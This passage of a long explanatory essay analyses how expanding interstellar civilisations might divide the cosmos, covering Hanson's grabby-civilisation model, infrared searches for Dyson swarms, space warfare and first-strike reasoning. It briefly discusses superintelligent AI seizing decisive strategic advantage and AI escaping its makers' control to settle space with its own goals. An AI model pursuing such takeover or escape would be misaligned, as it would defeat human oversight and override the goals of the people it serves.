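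Cook also tried a median lifetime of 500 billion years. His results still favoured short lifetimes, but Hanson pointed out that 60 per cent of the remaining probability was on cases with less than one expanding civilisation in the observable universe, which is too few to set a deadline. In these cases, short lifetimes are the only remaining explanation for why we live on a planet like ours. With two hard steps, a planet habitable for 100 times as long as the Earth would be 10,000 times as likely to produce a civilisation, so it would be very surprising to find ourselves on Earth.

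Hanson's reply shows that the deadline is one possible explanation, but not that it is more likely than the alternative. Much of the disagreement is about whether complex life can evolve around the small, dim stars that last longest. If astronomers found that it can't, the case for many owners would be much weaker.

### Expansion that nobody notices

Hanson's estimate of speed assumes that expanding civilisations change their regions so much that we would have noticed. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, thinks they would more likely spread quietly. He argues that once artificial intelligence can run and extend a civilisation's space industry without much help, the civilisation has good reasons to send out small probes as backups, archives and observatories, but no need to build an empire or capture most of a galaxy's starlight.

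Such probes could take little energy to launch. Ivliev calculates that a 10-kilogram probe moving at 1 per cent of the speed of light needs 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, about as much energy as sunlight delivers to a square kilometre near the Earth in nine hours. It could cross the galaxy in about 10 million years. Probes that lay dormant for long periods, rarely sent messages and left living planets alone would be almost impossible to see from another star. Failing to see a frontier would then be much weaker evidence that no one is expanding.

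Ivliev doesn't think the galaxy is full of these probes, because an old civilisation able to send them would probably have left some in the Solar System, and nobody has found any. His preferred explanation is that no such civilisation has arisen close enough to reach us. His paper presents a hypothesis supported by rough estimates, and it gives no way to calculate how many civilisations would choose to expand quietly.

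Hanson and colleagues considered a similar possibility, in which the changes are too subtle for us to have noticed from a distance, but we would notice them if we were inside an occupied region. Most of their model still holds in that case. It loses only its estimate of speed, because an empty-looking sky would no longer rule out slow expansion. They predict that astronomers might then find long circular arcs across the sky, where occupied regions border untouched space.

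Quiet probes like Ivliev's would be harder to fit into the model. If they leave living planets alone, new species can go on evolving around them, so there is no deadline to explain humanity's early appearance. It is also unclear whether such a civilisation owns anything. A dormant archive on an asteroid doesn't use its star's energy, and a later arrival could take that energy without disturbing the archive. A civilisation that arrives first secures territory only if it uses the resources there or can keep others away from them.

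### Searches for engineered galaxies

A civilisation that used a large share of a galaxy's starlight would make the galaxy dimmer in visible light and, because it would have to shed waste heat, brighter in the infrared. Astronomers usually imagine it collecting the light with Dyson spheres, which are swarms of solar collectors around stars. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, looked for this effect in 129 nearby galaxies. If the swarms absorb a fraction α of the starlight, the remaining 1 − α escapes and the absorbed part is re-emitted as heat.

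Dust also absorbs starlight and glows in the infrared, and so does material around the giant black holes at the centres of some galaxies. Curtis and colleagues therefore modelled the stars, dust, gas and black hole of each galaxy together, using its brightness at 24 wavelengths. To test the method, they added the light of imaginary swarms to the data, with 11 values of α from 0 to 50 per cent for each galaxy. In galaxies that had stopped forming stars, they could detect swarms that used as little as 4 or 5 per cent of the starlight.

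The light from every real galaxy could be explained without a swarm. For galaxies that were no longer forming stars and had no dominant black hole, the typical upper limit on α was below 0.3 per cent. From the whole sample, Curtis and colleagues conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 2.6 per cent of galaxies have swarms using a quarter of their starlight.

Other searches covered more galaxies in less detail. Curtis and colleagues report that Griffith's team examined about 100,000 objects in 2015 but could rule out only civilisations that used at least 50 to 80 per cent of their galaxy's starlight. Lacki's 2016 search covered about 3 million galaxies, some more than 2 billion light years away, but it could detect only galaxies hidden entirely behind a very cold screen.

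*WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) used a rule for searches that find nothing. If none of N galaxies shows a signal that the search would have detected, the 95 per cent upper limit on the fraction with such a signal is about 3/N. The study covered about 20,000 galaxies and estimated that any civilisation in them uses less than 1.7 to 2.9 per cent of its galaxy's starlight. Curtis and colleagues object that these percentages come from the brightness of a typical galaxy, not from measurements of each one. The study also left out every galaxy whose colours resembled those of an active black hole or a burst of star formation, so it could have excluded an engineered galaxy.

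These results make it unlikely that many nearby galaxies each contain a separate civilisation using much of its starlight. They are much weaker evidence against civilisations that spread from galaxy to galaxy. The 3/N rule assumes that each galaxy is an independent case, but a civilisation that had taken one galaxy would soon take its neighbours too, so finding 129 neighbouring galaxies empty is closer to one observation than to 129.

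Hanson's model also predicts that our own neighbourhood should be empty. If a fast-expanding civilisation had settled the nearby galaxies, it would almost certainly have reached ours, and we would not be here. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) therefore suggests that astronomers test the model by searching distant regions. It also notes that if most of the universe is already occupied, we live in an unusual part of it, which is in tension with the principle that the universe is much the same everywhere on large scales.

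Olson (2015), in *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations at cosmological distances*, calculated what a search for distant civilisations should look for. He considered 27 scenarios, with expansion speeds from 0.1 to 0.9 of the speed of light and different assumptions about how typical humanity's arrival date is. In the scenarios where he expected any domain to be visible, the nearest would typically cover about 1 per cent of the sky (about 2,000 times the area of the full Moon), give or take a factor of ten.

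A domain that large would contain so many galaxies that astronomers could find it without examining every galaxy. They could sample galaxies about a billion light years away in many directions and check whether those in one patch differed from the rest. Astronomers today search for signs of Dyson spheres, but a civilisation powered by small artificial black holes might have little use for them. Its galaxies could look normal in visible light and still give off extra heat.

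## What happens when unequal civilisations meet

In Olson's model, the first civilisation to reach a place keeps it for ever. In practice, a stronger civilisation might take the place from it, or leave the weaker one there and decide what happens from then on.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. He was writing about artificial intelligence, but the definition fits any agent, and "world" can mean any region in which rivals can reach one another. According to the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, the lead required depends on the situation, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, because the winner may have to be safe from every later attack.

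### From knowledge to control

A civilisation that knows more than its neighbour still has to turn that knowledge into weapons or industry. It then has to use them to gain control of matter and energy, and make sure these serve its own goals. It could fail at any of these steps.

Knowledge is worth little to a group that starts out too small. *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014) opened an online discussion of Bostrom's idea, in which Paul Christiano and others considered a project with a billion-dollar budget. Christiano pointed out that if the project became 1,000 times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces, and even at 10,000 times it would produce only a modest fraction of the world's output. A single ship of brilliant engineers arriving at an industrial planet would have the same problem. Christiano allowed one exception, a sudden change in the kinds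 of resources that matter. A company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources might end up with 90 per cent if the one thing it was good at became the only thing worth having.

Superior force may not be enough to take control either. One participant in the discussion gave Cortés and Pizarro as examples of a decisive advantage, since each conquered an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Others replied that the Spaniards had help from diseases they carried by accident and from many local people who hated their rulers. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that any clever invader would look for allies too. He is right, but invaders can recruit allies only if they can talk to them, and can spread diseases only to bodies like their own. Visitors from another planet might not be able to do either.

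The participants also disagreed about the years just after 1945, when only the United States had atomic bombs. These were far more powerful than any Soviet weapon, but there were few of them. One participant thought the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few more cities would not have crippled it.

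A civilisation might also choose not to use its advantage. But Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that many of the constraints on people would not apply to artificial systems. People are wary of staking everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, because losing it would harm them much more than doubling it would help. A machine whose goal is to compute as many digits of pi as possible would gain as much from a second galaxy as from the first, so it would take the bet at odds of 51 to 49.

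Even a successful conqueror has to control how the captured resources are used. If it wants the defeated civilisation's factories to calculate pi, it needs someone there who understands the factories and shares its goal. The losers might also wreck what they cannot keep. Destroying everything and rebuilding would be easier, but the conqueror would then get only raw materials, which it could often have found on an empty planet without a fight.

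### The race for a single star

These steps are easiest when the rivals share one solar system. The Sun holds 99.8 per cent of our solar system's mass and produces nearly all its energy. Suppose several powers on Earth learn to build machines that mine asteroids, turn the material into solar collectors, and use the power to mine more. The number of collectors would grow exponentially. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg described a plan for dismantling Mercury in this way. It would take 31 years, and 99 per cent of the material would arrive in the last four. A rival that started slightly late would be far behind when most of the material arrived.

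If each side's capacity doubles every T years, a lead of L years makes the leader 2^(L/T) times as large as its rival. With a doubling time of one year and a lead of three years, the leader is eight times as large. If both sides keep growing until they run out of shared material, the leader ends up with eight-ninths of it. It could take more by putting its collectors closer to the Sun, where they would shade its rival's. That much power would also let it decide who could leave for other stars. Some writers on space governance conclude that the contest for the galaxy would probably be decided before any ship left.

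Their readers have raised several objections. Any power with self-copying factories could use them on Earth first. Rivals with the same technology would all do the same at once, because waiting even a year would be ruinous, and somebody might gain a decisive advantage without going into space. A country also couldn't easily build such a system in secret. One critic compares today's asteroid researchers to a medieval blacksmith asked to build a modern battery factory. Closing that gap would take an effort larger than the Apollo programme, which other countries would notice. Shortages of rare materials or difficulty getting rid of waste heat might also slow the factories' growth.

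These objections are strong against any particular timetable, but weaker against the idea that one faction could come to own a solar system. Some of them imply only that the faction would win sooner.

However, the argument depends on both sides drawing on the same supply, and civilisations at different stars each have their own. Once the older one is collecting all its star's light, it stops growing at home and the younger one can catch up. If capacity doubles every year, even a 1,000-year lead gives no lasting advantage in energy from the home star. The lead helps only if the older civilisation has used the time to take other stars. So a race inside one solar system could settle which faction's goals a civilisation takes to the galaxy, but not what happens when that civilisation meets another.

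### How a technological lead runs out

Discoveries may run out as well. In *war in space*, the podcast presenter Wiblin says of civilisations at technological maturity, "There's nothing of meaningful use left for them to invent." In a simple model, a civilisation has made a fraction 1 − e^(−t/τ) of all useful discoveries after t years of science, where τ sets the pace. If τ is 1,000 years and one civilisation starts 1,000 years before another, the older has made 63 per cent of the discoveries when the younger starts with none. After another 5,000 years, the figures are 99.8 and 99.3 per cent. These numbers are invented, but any upper limit on technology would shrink the older civilisation's lead in a similar way.

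Two mature rivals can still differ in position and resources; one might have a million galaxies and the other ten. The larger one's advantage in a border war would be smaller than its size suggests, because the outcome would depend on what each side could bring there in time. If reinforcements had to come from within a million light years, both sides would draw on roughly equal volumes of space, and the rest of the larger domain would be too far away to help.

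A technological lead would be most useful before the younger civilisation matured. Suppose maturing takes 10,000 years and the older civilisation's frontier advances at half the speed of light. The frontier will reach the younger civilisation before it matures only if the two are within 5,000 light years of each other when that civilisation starts. For a domain 500 million light years in radius, the region within 5,000 light years outside the frontier has about 0.003 per cent of the domain's volume, so very few newcomers would start there, and nearly all the others would have time to mature before the two sides met.

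Very unequal meetings would then happen mainly inside territory the older civilisation already held, if it allowed new species to evolve there. This conclusion depends on technology having a limit that civilisations reach quickly compared with the time needed to travel between galaxies. If useful discoveries continued for billions of years, the older civilisation might be ahead at every meeting.

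### Attack and defence between the stars

In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, the AI researcher Millidge (2025) gives the most detailed argument that mature civilisations could defend themselves. He imagines a war between two civilisations, one using all the energy of the Milky Way and the other all the energy of Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away. If both are equally capable and careful, he thinks the attacker would have to use far more resources than the defender.

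The attacker's main difficulty is outdated information. It sees the other galaxy as it was 2.5 million years ago, and anything it sends takes at least another 2.5 million years to arrive. By then the stars will be where it predicted, but a settlement that has been changing course at random could be almost anywhere. The attacker must also spend energy accelerating whatever it sends. The defender has its power stations close by and only needs to push an approaching object slightly off course, because space is so empty that the object will then probably hit nothing.

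Invaders who wanted to stay would be even worse off. They would have to slow down, which might take thousands of years and would be visible the whole time. They would then have to build industry where the defender had long ago taken everything useful. The essay *colder war* quotes a similar analysis from Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Shadow*, in which an invading fleet has no supply lines to protect because it has to carry everything with it.

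It is less certain how much warning the defender would get. An object that left Andromeda at nine-tenths of the speed of light would arrive more than 250,000 years after the light from its launch, so a defender who noticed the launch would have plenty of time. But *colder war* also suggests that defenders in a solar system might not see very fast ships until it was too late. A beam of light gives no warning, because the defender would see no sign of it before it arrived.

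Millidge accepts this. His defender relies on being hard to find as its defence against beams. It spreads its population over billions of small settlements on irregular paths and keeps hidden reserves. This safety requires giving up dense centres, where minds could think fastest because signals would travel the shortest distances. A rival could therefore interfere with a civilisation's goals without conquering it. For example, if the defender's final goal was to build one gigantic mind, having to stay scattered might largely defeat that goal.

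The defender's advantage depends on distance. In orbit around a planet, everything is close together and moving fast, so an attack would be hard to avoid. Between planets, a target may have months to move out of the way. Millidge thinks the defender would have only a small advantage between neighbouring stars, and a larger one between galaxies. At the largest distances, the expansion of space carries groups of galaxies apart until they can't reach each other.

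He also limits his conclusion to defenders who prepare before any enemy appears. A young civilisation that had just filled its galaxy and kept everything valuable around its stars could lose most of it in a surprise attack. Humanity is much more vulnerable, because nearly everyone lives on one planet whose path a distant observer could predict.

Millidge says he is not a physicist and could easily be wrong on particular points. He has no simulation, and nobody can test how well a galaxy-sized defence would work. His claims about delay and the energy needed for acceleration rest on well-known physics, but his claim that defenders would detect and deflect nearly every attack is much more of a guess, since attackers would spend just as long improving their methods.

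If he is right, conquest would rarely be worthwhile. Attacking makes sense only if the galaxy's value to the attacker, multiplied by the chance of winning, exceeds the value of the resources lost in the war. Against a prepared defender, those losses would probably exceed the galaxy's value even if victory were certain. Even a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would end up with more of them if it didn't attack. Wiblin concludes that the universe would settle into a stable division, with each galaxy belonging to whoever colonised it first.

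The calculation changes if the attacker cares about more than the territory. A civilisation devoted to preventing suffering might discover that a neighbour was creating a great deal of it, and consider defeating the neighbour worth several galaxies. It might do better to offer a bargain, but only if the two sides could trust each other.

### How numbers can outweigh quality

A model of battles on Earth shows how much better an invader might have to be if it were badly outnumbered. Suppose that R defenders face G invaders. Each defender destroys r invaders per day, and each invader destroys g defenders per day. Then

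dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR.

If you multiply the first equation by rR and the second by gG, the right-hand sides are the same, so rR² and gG² always fall by equal amounts. The side that starts with the smaller of the two is wiped out first. This is Lanchester's square law. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, calls these quantities the sides' fighting strengths. Each is the quality of a side's units multiplied by the square of their number.

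*Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) gives the rule that an army facing one n times as large must be more than n² times as effective per soldier to win, because an army's strength grows with the square of its size. If 100 invaders face 1,000 defenders, the invaders win only if each of them is more than 100 times as effective as a defender. Effectiveness includes both firepower and the ability to survive, so the invaders would reach a hundredfold advantage if they destroyed targets ten times as fast and were ten times as hard to destroy.

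Numbers count for less if the larger side is divided. MacKay shows that if the larger force is split into N equal parts and the smaller force can fight them one at a time, the larger force's total strength falls to 1/N of what it was. If the 1,000 defenders are in ten separate groups, the invaders need to be only a little more than ten times as effective. This is a problem for Millidge's scattered defender, which is hard to hit from far away but might be easier to defeat piece by piece once an enemy is among its settlements.

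The square law assumes that every unit can aim at the enemy's units and that neither side receives reinforcements, according to *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025). The linear law, which *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) also describes, compares rR with gG, without the squares. Under this law, a tenfold advantage in quality would match the 1,000 defenders. Nobody knows whether either law would suit a war in which weapons took centuries to arrive and the defender could build replacements in the meantime, so the hundredfold figure illustrates how quality trades off against numbers but isn't evidence about space.

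### Harms that no one could stop

The case for defence would fail if a weapon could destroy everything it reached and nothing could block it. The usual example is vacuum decay. Physicists don't know whether empty space is in its most stable state. If it isn't, an extremely violent event might create a bubble of more stable space, which would grow at the speed of light and change the laws of physics for everything inside it. No one would see it coming, and moving settlements within a galaxy would not save them.

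Nobody has shown that this can happen, or how much energy it would take. It might need the output of a star or a whole galaxy. Other suggestions are even more doubtful. Faster-than-light travel would remove the delays that protect defenders, but it may be physically impossible. Hostile self-replicating machines would be easier to fight, unless they had time to multiply in an uninhabited region.

Vacuum decay would be a poor tool for conquest. The bubble would destroy the rivals' galaxies, leaving nothing to rule, and then the attacker's own, except any that the expansion of space had already carried out of reach. A civilisation that could start vacuum decay might still use the threat to keep a stronger neighbour away.

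The danger would grow with the number of independent civilisations. Suppose each has a one in a million chance of ever starting a bubble, on purpose or by accident. With a million civilisations, the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent, and with ten million it is more than 99.99 per cent. If weapons like this were possible, a cosmos divided among separate owners would not be stable. The oldest civilisation would have a reason to stop younger ones from becoming powerful, even if it didn't want their territory.

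### Whether to strike first

The "dark forest" argument, named after Liu Cixin's 2008 novel, holds that any civilisation that detects another should destroy it at once. Neither civilisation can be sure that the other is peaceful, or that it will still be peaceful and weak in 1,000 years, so each may attack first because it expects the other to. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) cites a 2018 argument by Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis that the lack of communication could push two civilisations into such a trap.

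Contact between civilisations can be dangerous even if neither is malicious. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, calculates that an ordinary one-tonne probe moving at half the speed of light carries as much energy as 3.3 billion tonnes of TNT, about half the yield of all the world's nuclear weapons. Any civilisation that can explore other stars quickly could accidentally destroy a city or much more. A species living on only one planet might see its neighbour's ability to travel as a threat in itself.

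Korhonen compares this reasoning with the early Cold War. In 1954 an advisory group of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed starting a war with the Soviet Union before it could build enough hydrogen bombs to threaten America. The planners thought that if there was some chance of war every year, it would come eventually, and that an early war would be less destructive than a late one. The United States did not attack, partly because it could not be sure of destroying all the forces that might strike back.

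An interstellar attacker would be even less sure. It would have to find all the important targets, hit them, leave nobody able to retaliate, and escape the attention of other civilisations that might then attack it. If each of these four tasks has an independent chance q of success, the chance that someone strikes back is 1 − q⁴, which is 18.5 per cent if q is 95 per cent and 34 per cent if q is 90 per cent. Korhonen estimates that the threat of losing 1 to 10 per cent of what they have may be enough to deter human states.

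Assuming that the four tasks are independent may exaggerate the risk of retaliation. If good information made them all succeed or fail together, the chance could be as low as 5 per cent. But the information would probably not be good. If a million civilisations were spread evenly through the galaxy, they would be about 200 light years apart, so an attack at nearly the speed of light would arrive about 400 years after what the attacker had observed. Appearances can also mislead. Korhonen imagines a sixteenth-century captain who sees the sails of pleasure boats off a modern resort and concludes that his warship has nothing to fear.

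Any survivors could eventually become a new threat. Korhonen says that 5,000 of them, growing at 1 per cent a year, could become seven billion in little more than 700 years. At that rate it would take about 1,400 years, which is still far shorter than the period for which the attacker wanted to be safe.

Korhonen's argument applies to civilisations that attack out of fear, but it is less convincing about those that want territory. He thinks a civilisation able to live in space would have plenty of room and no need to rob anyone, but an expanding civilisation always has a use for another star.

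Dam asks what a civilisation should do if undetected others may be watching. In his model, a civilisation that nobody attacks has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each time step. It has found a neighbour that will certainly attack from the second step onwards, with a 99 per cent chance of success each time. A first strike has a 90 per cent chance of destroying the neighbour before the second step. Over three steps, the civilisation is alive at the start of 2.63 steps on average if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing, so it should strike if nobody else exists.

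But a hidden observer might punish a civilisation that struck first and help one that had not. Dam proves that striking is guaranteed to remain the better choice only if the chance of any hidden party acting is below a threshold, which here is 0.722/(0.722 + 0.9), or about 44.5 per cent. Striking beats doing nothing by 0.722 steps when no hidden party acts, and doing nothing could beat striking by at most 0.9 steps when one does. With 200 steps after the first, the threshold falls to 3.9 per cent.

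Above the threshold, some beliefs about the hidden parties favour striking and others do not. Dam has therefore shown that the case for striking first can't rest on the neighbour alone, but he hasn't shown that striking first is a mistake. The same reasoning counts against any argument for peace that ignores hidden parties. His result also doesn't cover a civilisation that knows every other choice would destroy it. Jebari and Asker argued in 2024 that discovering one civilisation nearby would suggest that many others existed and that something was stopping them from attacking one another.

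### Who would decide in each case

If defenders have the advantage, each civilisation will keep roughly what it had when the frontiers met, so there will be many owners. The oldest may own the most, but that will give it no extra say in what its neighbours do with their galaxies. Any common rules will have to come from agreement.

If attackers have the advantage, the outcome depends on whether their victims can hit back. A civilisation that could disarm all its rivals before they responded might come to own everything within its reach. It would have to disarm even the rivals it had not found. If its rivals could retaliate, fear might keep the peace and leave each side free to pursue its own goals.

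That kind of peace would have to last for a very long time. Even if the chance of war were one in a million each year, the chance of at least one war within a million years would be 63 per cent. Two civilisations might avoid war for longer than our species has existed and still destroy each other before their first messages reached the next group of galaxies.

When one civilisation is far more developed than another, the stronger one decides what happens. Korhonen argues that it would gain no security by destroying a species that could never harm it, and he may be right. But the weaker species can lose control of its future even if nobody wants to destroy it. The stronger civilisation might take the light of the weaker species' star for its own project, or turn the planet into a nature reserve and forbid the inhabitants to leave. Similarly, chimpanzees have had no say as people cleared their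 forests in some places and protected them in others.

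## Whether expansion favours some goals over others

A civilisation can lose most of the reachable galaxies without anyone attacking it, if its goals make it spread more slowly than its rivals. Suppose ten ships leave one planet. Nine crews want a quiet home at the first good star, and the tenth wants to keep moving. If the tenth crew's first settlement founds two more, and each new settlement does the same, the twentieth generation will have about a million settlements, while the other nine crews will still have one each.

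Expansion could favour some goals without anyone intending it. Settlers have different goals, each settlement inherits the goals of its founders, and some goals make settlers travel faster or last longer. Natural selection among animals needs only these three conditions. If it also works on settlers, distant civilisations could come to look alike without any reflection or agreement, because those with other goals would own very little.

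### Dangers before departure

Selection may favour some goals before expansion begins. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) quotes a 1983 argument by the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman. They reasoned that societies that settle disputes by violence don't last long once they have weapons that could destroy them. In the societies that survive, practically every state and individual must have learned to respect other groups. The societies that last long enough to settle the galaxy would therefore be the ones least inclined to conquer it.

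Michael Papagiannis, another astronomer, made a similar argument in 1984. He thought the distances between stars would confine every civilisation to limited resources, and only those that gave up material growth would survive the crisis. The galaxy would then fill with "stable, highly ethical and spiritual civilizations".

Oesterheld's *Civilizational filters and distribution of values in the multiverse* generalises such arguments. It starts from Hanson's idea of a Great Filter, a step so difficult that very few planets get from lifeless matter to a civilisation that settles space. An early filter, such as the origin of cells, makes civilisations rare but has little effect on their values. A late filter can remove some kinds of civilisation more often than others.

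Which goals expansion favours depends on what stops most civilisations from spreading. War would favour peaceful civilisations. Climate change or a dangerous technology would favour those that coordinate well and can restrain their curiosity and economic growth. If most civilisations never care to leave home, the adventurous ones will have the most influence. Asteroids would give hardly any kind of civilisation an advantage. Oesterheld adds that a catastrophe can change a civilisation's values without destroying it. Artificial intelligence that escapes its makers' control is an extreme case, because the machines could settle space with goals of their own. He calls all these claims speculative.

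Sagan and Newman's conclusion doesn't follow from the danger of war alone, because a civilisation can avoid destroying itself by being peaceful at home, however it would treat strangers. Oesterheld's list of conditions that might accompany peace includes democracy and tolerance, but also nuclear deterrence and a worldwide authoritarian government. A dictatorship that had disarmed everyone else on its planet would also avoid destroying itself through war.

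Civilisations that are more likely to survive also won't necessarily hold more territory. Suppose that 5 of 50 aggressive civilisations and 25 of 50 peaceful ones survive. The peaceful survivors are five times as numerous, but if each aggressive survivor settles ten times as many galaxies as each peaceful one, the aggressive ones will hold two-thirds of the settled galaxies. Papagiannis's spiritual civilisations may also hold little territory, because one that has given up growth may live for a very long time around a single star.

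### Hanson's wave of settlers

Hanson, an economist, wanted to replace the astronomers' intuitions about alien societies with a formal model. In his model, settlers travel in craft called seeds between oases, which are places with usable resources, such as stars. Whoever reaches an oasis first keeps it, and the colony that grows there launches more seeds. Hanson assumes that settlers' values vary or can mutate, that colonies are free to act on those values, and that the wave of settlement has been travelling long enough for competition to select among them.

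Let N be the number of seeds that a colony launches, and A the number it must launch for one to survive the flight. The colony then has N/A successors on average. If it grows for a time s before launching, and its seeds fly a distance x at speed v, its line of descendants advances at an average speed of

w = x / (s + x/v).

Waiting longer gives the colony more seeds but lowers w. The settlers at the front are those with the highest w for which N/A is at least 1, because any line with fewer successors than that dies out.

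As an example with invented numbers, suppose that a new colony has the resources to launch one seed, that its resources double every 10 years, and that one seed in 1,000 survives a flight of 10 light years at half the speed of light. A colony that waits 100 years can launch about 1,000 seeds, so it has one successor on average, and its descendants advance 10 light years every 120 years. A colony that waits 200 years can launch about a million seeds and has about 1,000 successors, but each step takes 220 years. Its descendants get 10,000 light years from home 100,000 years after the faster colony's descendants, who have already settled the stars there. A colony that waits only 90 years can launch about 500 seeds, so the number of its descendants halves on average at each step and its line soon dies out.

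This is why Hanson concludes that, at a stable front, an average of only one seed launched from each oasis survives to found another colony. Any settlers who did better could give up their surplus for speed, by leaving earlier or flying further, and would pull ahead of everyone else. Settlers would also be willing to launch far fewer seeds to make each one sturdier. If the risk per light year is constant and one seed in a trillion survives a flight, halving that risk lets one in a million survive, so a million sturdier seeds produce as many survivors as a trillion ordinary ones.

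The model implies that, far from home, these settlers would mainly value whatever keeps them at the front, though it leaves open what they enjoy or believe. Those who fell behind would have inherited the same values, so they would hurry to catch up instead of staying to build something that lasts. Hanson compared the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. He thought this might explain why we see so much unused starlight and gas. A wave of settlers could have passed long ago, taken the resources that allow fast growth, and missed the Solar System.

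Settlers like these would have very little influence over how most matter is used. A slower wave with different goals could follow and take what they left behind. Hanson points out that if a second wave started from the same place and moved at much less than 79 per cent of the first wave's speed, it would have reached much less than half of the first wave's volume, since 0.79³ is about a half. At 90 per cent, though, it would have reached almost three-quarters. He says that neglecting slower waves is perhaps the most serious gap in his analysis.

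### Generations and runaways

Hanson's argument is strongest if settlers move in short hops. Sandberg (2018) notes in *Space races* that short distances between settlements mean many generations, and so a lot of time for evolutionary pressure to act. The long-range settlement scheme he and Armstrong worked out in *Eternity in six hours* has very few generations, because each launch site sends out far more probes than most earlier schemes assumed.

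A wave of colonisation that crosses a billion light years in hops of 10 light years takes 100 million generations. If one new colony in a million had different goals from its parent, the goals would change about 100 times along each line of descent. If the home system instead sent one probe directly to each galaxy, and that probe sent others to the galaxy's stars, each line would have only two generations and about a two-in-a-million chance of a change. Hanson said in an April 1998 mailing-list message that it was unclear how much such settlers would mutate.

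Even without mutation, the first ships could carry different goals if different groups launched them. A civilisation might try to prevent a race by forbidding anyone to leave without permission, but Hanson argued in another message that runaways would be very hard to catch. They would already be travelling at the fastest speed settlers can sustain, so pursuers would have to go faster than they could sustain. If half the pursuers were lost at each hop, a chase of 20 hops would have to begin with about a million of them for one to arrive. Hanson estimated that the resources needed for a chase would grow roughly exponentially with the runaways' lead. Wei Dai replied that other settlers in the same area would have to enforce the ban. That could work if most of them wanted it to hold, but those who stopped to enforce it would fall behind the rest.

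In a 2004 essay on the future of human evolution, Bostrom describes how competition could remove what people value even if nobody ever left the Earth. In one scenario, minds running on computers find it efficient to hand over more and more of their work to standard modules, until the economy is extremely complex and productive but has nobody conscious in it. In another, pleasures such as music, humour and play disappear. These may have evolved partly to show off qualities that are hard to fake. If future agents can prove their quality with less effort, those who still spend time on them may lose ground to those who only work.

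His remedy is a singleton, which could tax the activities that drive out valuable ways of life and subsidise the others. Competition could continue, but different traits would become profitable. Without a singleton, any group that gave up some productivity to protect its pleasures would be at a disadvantage against groups that did not.

This remedy has to come early. Once ships have left in many directions, no agency at home can tax their crews, and if Hanson is right, it can't catch them either. In Hanson's (2008) *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Genes coordinate within a body and animals within a group, but on any larger scale they mostly compete. If a civilisation spreads before it has learned to coordinate on a larger scale than animal groups do, its settlers will probably evolve as animals have.

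*Predicting what future people value* treats Hanson's and Bostrom's essays as sources of important considerations, not as successful predictions. That seems right, because the essays show what would happen if competition were intense and nobody controlled it, but they can't show that those conditions would hold.

### Whether caution would lose ground

The same reasoning applies between civilisations. Some goals give more reason to expand than others, so, other things being equal, the civilisations with the largest domains should tend to have goals that favour expansion. Some writers call this grabby values selection. It would make the eventual owners of the cosmos more alike than civilisations in general, and it would apply to humanity's descendants as much as to aliens.

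Concern about suffering could plausibly lose ground to other goals, depending on how much suffering expansion is expected to cause. Suppose two civilisations both value happiness, but only one minds causing suffering. The concerned civilisation expects each new galaxy to yield 10 units of happiness and x units of suffering, so it values the galaxy at 10 − x, while the indifferent one values it at 10. If x is more than 10, the concerned civilisation will stay at home. If x is 1, it has almost as much reason to expand as its rival, and it loses ground only if its precautions take time or energy.

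A civilisation that cares about suffering could not put off all its precautions until it had finished expanding. It would have to prepare to avoid a terrible war before it met a rival. The machines that do the settling might be able to suffer. Sabotage or a small error could also turn a project for making happy minds into one that makes miserable minds, a risk that would worry an indifferent civilisation less. People today who care a great deal about suffering also often doubt that anyone should settle space at all. If the same is true elsewhere, concern for suffering could disappear from the cosmos because those who hold it chose not to compete.

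Something similar could happen inside a single civilisation. People who worried about suffering might join the expansion to make it more careful. But if their precautions slowed it, the others would have a reason to push them out, and the ones who stayed would be those who did not insist on the precautions.

Proponents of this argument regard it as almost trivially true that some goals spread better than others, but they are very unsure how much this matters. If a civilisation fixes its goals before it expands, expansion can't favour some goals over others within it, which leaves only competition with other civilisations. That competition could be weak if nearly every civilisation can travel close to the speed of light, because one only moderately keen to expand would then be about as fast as a fanatical one. Competition also might not favour the civilisations that expand fastest. If vacuum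 decay is possible, a civilisation that cared only about ending suffering might use it to destroy a region that faster rivals had settled.

### Expanding first and choosing later

A civilisation with almost any goal could copy the fastest expanders and turn to its own goal afterwards. Suppose one civilisation wants to fill its galaxies with people leading rich and happy lives, and another wants only to spread. The first could send out probes identical to the second's, except for an instruction about what to do once the race to expand is over.

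The instruction would barely slow a probe. A probe already has to carry an artificial intelligence, navigation records and the plans for an industrial base, so a further goal might add only a billionth to the data. The data would also account for little of the probe's mass, most of which would be engines, fuel, shielding and machinery. On one rough estimate, the extra data would slow the probe by a trillionth, leaving it a hundredth of a light year behind after a journey of 10 billion light years. Chance factors, such as uneven spacing of the stars, would affect its progress far more. The instruction could even be to wait for further orders, so that the civilisation could go on thinking about its goals while its probes travelled.

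Some delay before launching would also make little difference to how far a civilisation could expand. If it deliberates for 1,000 years and its probes then travel for a billion years at nearly the speed of light, the delay shortens their reach by 1,000 light years, or a millionth of the distance. If it has an equally fast rival a billion light years away, the border between them would move by only 500 light years. A civilisation with no rival would lose about 3,000 of its 20 billion reachable galaxies, based on Ord's figure of three per year.

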